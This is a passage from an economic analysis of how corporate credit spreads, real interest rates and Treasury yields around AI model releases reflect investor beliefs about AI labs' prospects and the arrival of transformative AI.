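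Both labs do have very large fixed obligations of another kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. Peterson, writing a month earlier, cited press reports of at least $518 billion. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

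If the payments are spread evenly within each of those periods, they are worth about $520 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate, or over a third of Anthropic's fully diluted value at listing. They are less of a burden than ordinary debt because Anthropic receives computing power in return. But some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, and these would act much like debt if its sales collapsed.

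Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay for them if demand is weak. If Anthropic defaulted within five years in all of the worst tenth of outcomes, a swap on its debt would cost about 126 basis points, assuming 40 percent recovery and no premium for risk. That is close to Intel's price in October and a third of Oracle's in December. The comparison relies on Anthropic's own forecast, and a lab that loses a race may do worse than its planners thought possible.

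### One losing lab or a general bust

If investors expected one lab to win and had a good idea which, they would demand higher spreads on the debt of the other labs' suppliers and lenders. Spreads for the expected winner's partners would hold steady or narrow. If investors instead feared that AI would earn too little to repay its costs, spreads would widen for every company that had borrowed to build it.

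These patterns are harder to tell apart when investors expect one winner but don't know which. In the two-lab example, if investors went from being certain of a shared market to being certain of a single winner, the value of each lab's debt would fall from $0.5 trillion to $0.25 trillion, just as it might in a bust. The two values would move in opposite directions only when news favoured one lab. If A's chance of winning rose from 50 to 60 percent, its debt would rise in value to $0.30 trillion and B's would fall to $0.20 trillion.

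Bond price movements in autumn 2025 look more like a sign of doubt about one lab, OpenAI. From 1 September to 14 November, spreads widened by 48 basis points for Oracle, 15 for Meta and 10 for Alphabet, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2025). The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025) reported that Oracle's debt had lost almost 5 percent since mid-September, while comparable technology debt lost about 1 percent. Shares of companies tied to OpenAI also fell behind those of companies tied to Alphabet that year.

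Oracle's swap spreads have also moved after news about OpenAI. On 28 April 2026, after a report that OpenAI had missed its targets for new users and sales, the spread rose by up to 7 basis points to about 177, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Bonds issued by CoreWeave and by SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell sharply. The 4 December record came on the day Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent.

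But even in April the losses spread beyond OpenAI's circle. A week-old bond from the data-centre company Edged Compute fell to 97.25 cents on the dollar. Developers who expected to lease a Nevada data centre to Nvidia had to pay 6.74 percent on new bonds, compared with 5.9 percent in February. Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring Global Investments, said that when OpenAI misses its numbers, the market "quickly marks the whole complex wider".

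By October 2026 spreads had widened generally. Alphabet's swaps hit a record price, even though many investors see it as OpenAI's main rival. If lenders had simply been moving their confidence from one lab to another, its swaps should have held steady or become cheaper. Oracle's swap price rose 26 basis points and SoftBank's 24 overnight in mid-October, while Amazon's rose by at most 6.9 on 30 October. The percentage increases were closer, at 10 percent for Oracle, 6 percent for SoftBank and 8 percent for Amazon. A shared worry that raised every borrower's risk by a similar proportion would produce moves like these.

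Credit prices since October 2026 therefore seem to reflect fear of a bust in AI spending, with an extra premium for OpenAI's most indebted partners. They don't reflect fear of a recession, because spreads on highly rated corporate debt in general were near their tightest since the Covid pandemic, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026). When it was published, highly rated companies had already issued more than $1.5 trillion of bonds that year.

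One lab's failure would not necessarily bankrupt its suppliers. If OpenAI stopped paying and Anthropic or Google took its customers, those labs would need more computing power, and Oracle could rent them the data centres OpenAI had left. Oracle would lose heavily only if total demand were low, if computing prices had fallen, or if the buildings suited nobody else. The price of Oracle's credit default swaps is therefore probably more sensitive to how much the AI industry earns than to which lab earns it.

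At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of lease commitments for data centres and cloud capacity, running for 15 to 19 years, according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle's race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. OpenAI's contract with Oracle lasts only five years. Even if OpenAI won the AI race and paid in full, Oracle would need customers for that capacity for another ten years or more.

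### Heavy borrowing and hedging

Spreads can widen simply because companies sell more bonds than investors want at the old price. The largest AI builders issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025 up to mid-November, more than four times their yearly average over the previous five years. They issued another $220 billion in 2026 up to 10 August, about $207 billion more than in the same period of 2025, according to CTV News (2026). Goldman Sachs expected $400 billion in 2027. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) estimated that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had borrowed about $500 billion for AI by early October.

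A fund that already owns many of Meta's bonds will want a higher yield to buy more, even if it is certain that Meta will repay. "You increase supply and the prices go down", said Jones, an investor at the wealth manager Rathbones quoted in Vossos and Martin (2026), who was not predicting defaults. But insurers, which had been among the most eager buyers, were still far below their limits on holding this debt, so the market could absorb more before supply alone became a serious problem.

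Microsoft offers a rough test of the supply explanation. By mid-November 2025 it was the only large AI builder that had not sold bonds that year, according to The DESK's *BofA*, and it was among the least affected by wider spreads, as the explanation predicts. However, Amazon and Google were also among the least affected, even though both had sold bonds. All three had enough cash from their existing businesses to pay for their data centres, so lenders seem to have cared about more than supply.

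New bonds should affect swap prices less directly, but demand for hedges can also distort those prices. Banks that had made construction loans connected to Oracle bought swaps on its debt to protect themselves, as did hedge funds. Trading in Oracle swaps reached $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier. People worried about AI in general may also buy an easily traded swap to hedge loans that have no swaps of their own. Their purchases raise the price of insuring Oracle's debt for reasons that have little to do with Oracle or OpenAI.

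Oracle's rating may also be adding to the spread. Many funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance. Investors may charge extra for the risk that one more downgrade would force all those funds to sell, even if Oracle keeps paying its debts.

### Shared suppliers, guarantees and strong parents

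The credit price of a company that supplies several labs can't track the prospects of any one of them. CoreWeave rents computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its credit default swaps cost over 1,000 basis points in October 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so the price could not have been just a forecast that OpenAI would lose. CoreWeave was also losing money, and higher interest rates hurt heavily indebted companies first.

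Guarantees can hide a project's risk almost completely. When a large technology company guarantees the rent on a data centre, lenders mostly judge that company's credit and have little reason to care whether the lab using the building wins or loses. The day before the April sell-off, for example, Hut 8, a company with roots in bitcoin mining, sold $3.25 billion of investment-grade bonds to build a data centre tied to Google.

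Oracle and Microsoft show how much a company's size affects its swap prices. OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue (Dubitsky 2026, *AI Patient Zero*) and 45 percent of Microsoft's (Webull, *Alphabet vs. Oracle*). Their swap prices still differ, which suggests that the prices measure more than lenders' faith in OpenAI. Microsoft can pay its debts from Windows, Office and the rest of its cloud business, whereas Oracle has been spending more cash than it brings in.

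The gap between Oracle's and Alphabet's spreads has the same problem, because it reflects the difference between a heavily indebted company and a rich one as well as the difference between OpenAI and Google. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion owes $100 billion, and its AI business makes up $1 trillion of its value. If that business became worthless, shareholders would lose a quarter of their money, but the remaining $3 trillion would still cover the debt thirty times over. Google could therefore lose the race for advanced AI outright with little effect on its lenders.

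## Real interest rates and the arrival date of transformative AI

A US government bond pays the same amount whichever AI company wins, so its price depends on how much investors value a dollar in the future. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who expected AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, would save less, which would raise real interest rates. Because real rates were low at the time, they concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years, and no particularly high chance within 30 to 50.

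In November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned the post into an academic paper with more evidence, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a 2026 version that makes the same argument. All versions rely on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In the United States, investors can observe it in the yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose principal rises with consumer prices.

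Chow and colleagues preferred bonds to shares because AI could move share prices either way. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise future profits, but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

### Why the prospect of AI should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without things now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people think this way, interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. The standard equation, with extinction risk and uncertainty included, is

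r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption that people expect, ρ is how strongly they prefer having things sooner, and δ is the yearly chance of human extinction. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. σ is the standard deviation of growth, which measures how uncertain growth is. The last term accounts for precautionary saving, the money people set aside in case things go badly.

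With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and certain growth of 2 percent, r is 3 percent. If everyone learned that growth would be 30 percent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, r would be 31 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would add five points to either figure. Uncertainty lowers r through precautionary saving. If σ were 10 percent, r would fall by one point at a γ of 1 and by ten points at a γ of 4.

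Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so it helps to consider a bond that pays $1 after T years. Suppose that AI arrives within that time with probability p, and that it leads to extinction or unlimited abundance, the two extremes in which a future dollar is worthless. The bond then has value only in the other futures, and its price falls to 1 − p times what it would otherwise have been. The yield is minus the logarithm of the price, divided by T, so it rises by

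−ln(1 − p) / T

A 50 percent chance of transformative AI halves the bond's price. That adds 2.3 percentage points to a 30-year bond's annual yield and 6.9 points to a ten-year bond's, because the same loss is spread over fewer years.

An extra dollar would lose its value gradually after AI took off. With 30 percent annual growth and a γ of 1, it would still be worth 77 percent of its earlier value after one year, and 7 percent after ten, when consumption would have grown about 14-fold. The model in the 2023 post allows for this gradual decline. In the model, growth stays at 1.8 percent until transformative AI arrives, which has some chance of happening each year. If it arrives, there is an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent and a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out.

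The table compares the 30-year real rate from the model with the rate from the simple formula. In the main case, the yearly chances of transformative AI arriving come from a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and imply a 45 percent chance that it arrives by 2043.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the post's model (points) | Rise if a dollar becomes worthless (points) |
|---|---|---|
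| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 13.9 |

Whether AI turns out well makes little difference to the 30-year rate. In the main case, raising the chance that it causes extinction from zero to 100 percent moves the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A high rate would therefore be evidence that investors expected something enormous, but it wouldn't show whether they were hopeful or afraid.

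### Yields in 2022 and 2026

The US 30-year real yield ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, after averaging 0.7 percent over the year. In 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues could not compare these yields directly with their model, which gives a real rate of 2.8 percent even with no chance of transformative AI, so they compared changes instead. They argued that if investors had expected transformative AI as early as Cotra did, rates should have been about three percentage points above their usual level.

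Yields have risen a good deal since. The ten-year real yield was 2.95 percent on 3 December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real yield was about the same on 24 September (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), after reaching 3.05 percent in July, the highest since the Treasury brought back the 30-year bond in 2010 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026, *3% Real TIPS Yields*). The record is 4.40 percent, set between 1998 and 2001.

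Converting these yields into probabilities requires guessing what the real rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI. The table shows the results of the simple formula for a yield of 2.95 percent.

| Real rate without AI | Implied chance within 10 years | Implied chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 33% | 69% |
| 0% | 26% | 59% |
| 1% | 18% | 44% |
| 2% | 9% | 25% |

The ten-year yield is still hard to reconcile with short timelines. For investors to see a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, the real rate without AI would have to be about −4 percent. The 30-year yield is much less informative, since the implied chance could be a quarter or more than two thirds depending on the rate without AI, which nobody can observe. Assuming that rate is 1 percent, the implied chance of transformative AI within 30 years has risen from about 16 percent at the end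 of 2022 to 44 percent now.

Forecasts of AI's arrival have moved much further than yields. The 2023 paper cited Cotra's median date of 2040 and two surveys of machine learning researchers with medians around 2060. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) notes that the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 2060 to about 2028 in the four years to March 2026. It also cites a survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024, that gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 edition.

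The Metaculus forecasters gave about a 75 percent chance of general AI by 2031. If general AI led at once to 30 percent growth or extinction, the ten-year yield should be about 14 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. So either bond investors disagree with the forecasters about when general AI will arrive, or they expect it to change the economy slowly. Kirchner suggests in *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* that the modest rise in yields could reflect reasonable doubts about the speed and scale of AI's spread. The 2023 reading of bond yields was about growth and survival rather than AI capabilities, so investors could have been right on those questions even if AI has advanced much faster than most people expected. The ten years covered by that reading have not ended.

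In March 2026, Basil Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Real yields began to rise steeply soon afterwards. The ten-year real yield rose from 1.9 percent in early May to 2.2 percent by July, while expected inflation fell (Axios, *The bond market's new bet on interest rates*, 2026).

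### Evidence that expected growth raises rates

The argument depends on interest rates responding to expected growth. For the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. The line fitted to the ten-year data matches the US yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 with growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade, and the UK's −0.2 percent with 0.7 percent. Extending the line to a yield of 2.95 percent gives growth of about 4 percent a year, which is fast for a rich country but far below 30 percent.

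They warned against taking this line seriously. Data on inflation-linked bonds go back only to 1985 in the UK and 1999 in the US. The ten-year periods overlap, and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together, so the chart has far fewer independent observations than points. Data on ordinary bonds from 39 countries, going back to 1954, show a similar pattern between interest rates and growth when neither is adjusted for inflation, but inflation could explain much of it.

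The 2023 paper has better tests. Chow and colleagues used professional forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries over about 30 years to estimate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds exist. They also tested whether real rates rose when forecasters raised their long-term growth expectations, and whether rates responded to bursts of valuable patents, which should change expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy. They found a clear link in both tests. These results reasonably support the direction of the effect, but forecasters did not expect 30 percent growth in any of these countries, so the size of the response to transformative AI is an extrapolation.

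Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they turned to evidence on how people respond to expectations about their own deaths. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but a person with a fatal illness may still save for their children, and people expecting extinction would not have that reason to save.

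### Expectations inferred from capital spending

Companies' spending on data centres offers a second way to estimate expected growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even.

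In the model, the amount of equipment and buildings that companies want rises in proportion to AI's productivity. About a quarter of this stock wears out each year, so if the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. If productivity is then multiplied by x, the companies must spend $155 billion in 2024 to replace old stock and $620(x − 1) billion to reach the new level, then $155x billion a year from 2025 to 2027 to maintain it. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion over the four years, which makes x about 2.7.

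Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. By 2030 AI would have made the economy about 5 percent larger with neither jump, 20 percent with one, and 58 percent with both. They infer from share prices that the chance of another jump after 2030 is 4 percent a year. Long-run growth would average about 7 percent a year.

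The safe real interest rate still rises only slightly in the model. With risk aversion of 3, it goes from 3.63 percent without AI to between 3.81 and 4.18 percent, depending on how many jumps occur by 2030. One reason is that a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump would add only about four points to the rate even if the jump made a future dollar worthless, and a jump in this model at most roughly doubles consumption. The other reason is precautionary saving, since nobody knows when the next jump will come and cautious people save in case it doesn't. If AI made up almost the whole economy, the rate would rise by about two points at a risk aversion of 1, but by less than 0.1 of a point at 6. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which Wachter and Wachter think could hold US yields down by another 0.2 to 0.4 points.

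This seriously challenges the 2023 reading. Investors could expect AI to transform the economy over several decades without pushing yields up much, as long as they expected growth in rare and uncertain jumps. It challenges the conclusion about short timelines less, because a high chance of sustained 30 percent growth within ten years would still raise yields by several percentage points in most models of this kind.

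Share prices would not reveal whether investors expect transformative AI either. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a claim on everything people consume costs 49.5 times a year's consumption with or without AI, because the higher return investors require exactly offsets the higher expected growth.

Capital spending may also overstate expected growth if the companies are racing for a single prize. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that firms in a winner-take-all race together invest more than they would if they cooperated. Wachter and Wachter recalculated x for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and got values from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But heavy spending could mean either that investors expect a very large market or that several companies each expect to win a smaller one. In the second case, their expectations can't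 all be right, as in the big market delusion.

### Would people really spend before a catastrophe?

Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year would expect to repay only $5 on average for every $10 borrowed at zero interest. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that such a person should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100 percent. Few people behave like this. Banks want collateral or a steady income, a borrower who survives still has to repay the whole loan, and many people would rather plan for the futures in which they live.

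Rates can rise without anyone borrowing if people save less. A wealthy investor who took the risk of extinction seriously could sell bonds and spend the money. The effect on rates depends on how much wealth such investors hold. Chow and colleagues suggest treating market prices as a rough average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If investors with a tenth of all wealth gave a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years and the rest gave none, the average would be 5 percent and the ten-year yield would rise by only half a percentage point. Low yields are therefore evidence that the people who hold most wealth are not acting on a high risk of extinction, but a worried minority could be hard to detect.

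### Growth that leaves a dollar just as useful

The argument also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can give people things that no amount of money buys today, such as a treatment for an incurable disease, as well as more of what they already buy. Someone who expects such a treatment has a good reason to save for it. If consumption doubled in ten years but new inventions also made each dollar twice as useful, an extra dollar would keep its value and the interest rate would not rise.

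The 2023 paper covers models with new goods, and Chow and colleagues argue that the link between growth and rates holds across the main kinds of asset-pricing model. The size of the growth also helps their case, because after ten years of 30 percent growth, new goods would have to make each dollar about 14 times as useful to cancel the effect on rates when γ is 1.

Most people might not share in the growth either. The 2023 post argues that the rich would then determine the interest rate, since they own most of the assets, and that 30 percent economy-wide growth could hardly leave everyone else behind. In some newer models, however, interest rates fall. In one described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent but the safe rate falls close to zero.

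### Deficits, inflation and bond sales

Many things besides AI move interest rates. Chow and colleagues attributed the rise of about two percentage points in real yields during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. They argue that the effect of 30 percent growth would be large enough to outweigh all other influences. That argument is reasonable for ruling out a high chance of transformative AI soon, but it does not help interpret the rise of about one percentage point in the ten-year real yield between May and December 2026, which is small enough to have ordinary causes.

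Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in long-term yields to credit to AI. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports the view of Jacob Manoukian at JPMorgan Private Bank that higher yields may reflect an expected productivity boom. According to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and more to inflation and government deficits. If AI explained a fifth of a one-point rise in the ten-year real yield, the simple formula would imply an extra 2 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years.

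AI can also raise yields through borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that real yields in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. This borrowing would raise yields even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom in which optimism raises the real rate while companies build, but the economy ends up with more capital and a lower rate than before.

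Long-term Treasury yields moved differently in two AI sell-offs in autumn 2026. The ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points during an AI scare on 15 October, despite two reports of unexpectedly high inflation, according to Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. When AI shares sold off again in early November, long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that deficits, rather than AI, had been pushing yields up. Neither episode is a strong test, because AI shares can fall because of new regulation or lower profits for a few companies without any change in investors' views of growth over ten years.

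### Whether bond investors have thought about it

A market price contains information only if traders have looked for it. A reader of the 2023 post objected that a look inside trading firms would turn up no estimate of the chance of transformative AI. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm where many staff had probably heard the arguments, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates. Readers also argued about Covid-19, which people on the same forum were discussing in January 2020, weeks before share prices fell on 20 February.

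Chow and colleagues replied that investors were unlikely to ignore the money they could make by betting on a rise in interest rates. A three-percentage-point rise would reduce the value of $17 trillion of privately held Treasury bonds by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion. Counting only bonds with more than ten years to run, they put the potential gain from the bet at about $1 trillion. But someone who expects sudden extinction would not expect to live to collect it.

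The bet on rising real yields has done fairly well. The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.35 percentage points between the end of 2022 and September 2026, enough to cut the price of a fund of long inflation-linked bonds by roughly a quarter, before the interest that a short seller owes. That does not show that investors had overlooked AI, since a rise in yields caused by government deficits would have produced the same profit. It is also harder now to claim that bond traders have never considered AI, because banks publish estimates of its effect on yields. But those estimates concern a productivity boom, and there is much less evidence that investors are considering economic growth of 30 percent or human extinction.

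### Why a bond yield can't identify the winner

In the interest-rate equation, g is the growth of total consumption and δ is the chance that everyone dies. Neither term depends on which lab builds the AI. Suppose again that labs A and B compete for a prize of either $2 trillion or $4 trillion, and investors own equal fractions of both. Their wealth depends only on the size of the prize, so a government bond has the same price whether they expect one lab to take everything or both to share it. If A overtook B, the labs' share prices would move in opposite directions, but the bond's yield would stay the same.

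The contest between labs could still affect yields. A dominant lab might charge high prices and slow AI's spread, which would reduce growth (g) and lower yields. A close race might tempt labs to neglect safety, which would increase the danger (δ) and raise yields. But a change in the expected arrival date of transformative AI could move yields in the same ways, so an investor couldn't tell from the bond market alone which had changed.

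## Treasury yields around model releases

The level of a bond yield depends on deficits, inflation and many things besides AI, but a change in yields around the release of a strong model is easier to connect to AI. Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, although in standard theory news of faster growth or more danger from AI should raise them.

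### How large the fall was

Yields on some Treasury bonds fell by more than 10 basis points on average across the releases, and they were still lower six weeks later. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. This timing is plausible because some outsiders see new models early. METR, a group that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so a day soon after one release was often also shortly before another. To separate the effects, Andrews and Farboodi fitted the equation

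Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in a yield on day t, and the sum has one term for every release within 30 trading days of that day. The number j is the day's distance from the release, negative before it and positive after it, and ε(t) is the part of the change that the releases don't explain. A day that comes five days after one release and 20 days before another counts towards both α(5) and α(−20). The sum of all the α values is the total effect of a typical release. The method assumes that releases have similar effects and that the effects of overlapping releases add up.

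Yields move for many reasons, so 30 arbitrary dates might also show a fall. A permutation test measures how often that would happen. It repeats the calculation 5,000 times, each time on randomly chosen trading days, with as many in each year as there were real releases. If 2 percent of the random results show a larger fall than the real one, the p-value is about 4 percent, because the test also allows for an equally unusual rise.

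The permutation test would be misleading if the timing of releases within a year were not random, for example because labs hurry out models in response to one another. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ran a time-shift test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs a long run of data after the last release, so it leaves out eight of the 30 dates. The table shows p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested.

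| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result for all 30 releases is significant only in the permutation test with the shorter window. Andrews and Farboodi found stronger evidence when they sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, but did not move unusually around the other 13. Yields also tended to fall further when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount, although this pattern disappeared in the longer window.

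News of slower progress didn't raise yields, though it should have if news of faster progress lowers them. One explanation is that the 13 releases were not really news of slower progress. On another Metaculus question, the average forecast probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose even around those 13, by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

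The fall in yields holds up in most checks. Dropping any single release date changes little, but dropping certain pairs or trios removes the statistical significance. The single dates tested include the release of GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The results for long bonds also hold when the fake dates come only from days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. PIMCO, a large bond manager, did a simpler analysis of 43 release days since January 2023. The real interest rate that bond prices imply for the period from five to ten years ahead fell by about 100 basis points in total on those days, but rose by about 100 over the whole period. PIMCO did not compare its 43 days with random ones.

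### What a typical release would mean for growth

To infer investors' beliefs from the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi used the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for years 11 to 20. Around a typical release, those rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary dates. In the interest-rate equation, this fall could come from lower expected growth, g, or from a lower yearly chance, δ, of an event that makes money worthless, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. With a γ of 2, expected growth would have to fall half as much as the interest rate to explain the whole drop. A typical release therefore lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, lowered the expected yearly chance of such an event by 0.098 points, or did some of each.

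Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but it compounds over time, so it would lower them more for distant years. The fall was about the same for near and distant years, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome cannot explain all the price changes either, because it would not affect the price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. That relative price rose for maturities of nine years or more, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

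These figures are hard to believe when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so investors must have put it at nearly 3 percent to begin with, unless news between releases kept raising it. Andrews and Farboodi consider some of the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations, but they still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because model releases move the prices of assets with no direct link to AI. That conclusion depends on why yields fell, since ordinary news about inflation or government budgets could also cause a fall of 10 basis points.

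### Open-weight and closed models

All the flagship models in the main sample of 30 were closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the exercise with 47 releases between November 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. In the median case, long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around a closed release and rose by roughly 10 around an open-weight one. Over all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. When Björkegren allowed for overlapping windows, the 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points after a closed release and rose by 11 to 15 after an open one. The difference between the two was very unlikely to be due to chance.

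Comparing Treasury yields after open and closed model releases is the closest existing test of whether bond investors care who gains from AI. Open and closed models use much the same technology, but a lab can charge more for a closed one. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models sell for 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones. If yields responded only to how good AI had become, both kinds of release should have moved them in the same direction. Björkegren suggests the difference could reflect beliefs about who will receive the gains or how the technology will spread.

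Björkegren also gives reasons for caution. In several checks, the rise after open releases was too small to distinguish from the general trend in yields, although the gap between open and closed releases persisted. Open releases also tend to be less capable than closed ones and more often come from Chinese labs. He tested both differences and found that neither explained the pattern, but leaderboard scores may not capture a model's economic importance. The release dates might also have coincided with unrelated market news.

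Overlapping windows are a bigger problem here than in the smaller sample. With 47 releases in under three years, the average trading day falls within about two windows. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so it is almost impossible to tell from the days around them which kind of release moved yields. The choice of date also matters. Andrews and Farboodi date OpenAI's o1 model from its preview in September 2024, while Björkegren uses the full release that December.

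The gap in yields between open and closed releases is 15 to 18 basis points for inflation-protected bonds, compared with 27 to 30 for ordinary Treasuries. The difference reflects inflation expectations, which rose after open releases and fell after closed ones. This is hard to explain by who gains from AI, because cheaper AI should, if anything, lower prices. It fits better with another of Björkegren's suggestions, that open-weight models let many more companies invest in AI, which would immediately increase borrowing and spending.

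The two studies appear to disagree about whether yields moved differently around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back. Björkegren found no meaningful difference, but that split produced Andrews and Farboodi's clearest result. The mix of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Forecasts moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so the releases that brought forecasts forward include both kinds, and their opposite effects on yields cancel out. Among closed releases alone, Björkegren also estimates larger falls in yields when forecasts moved forward, but these estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open-weight, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result was less statistically significant.

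### A race to own AI

The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled the division of gains in two ways, with opposite results for interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will one day replace all human workers and that the wages they used to earn will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that income depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives:

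share(i) = (k(i) / K)^λ / average of (k / K)^λ

Here k(i) is the household's capital, K is average capital, and λ measures how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, everyone gets the same. When λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer than average gets 10 percent more, and when λ is 4 it gets 46 percent more. As λ grows without limit, the richest households take almost everything.

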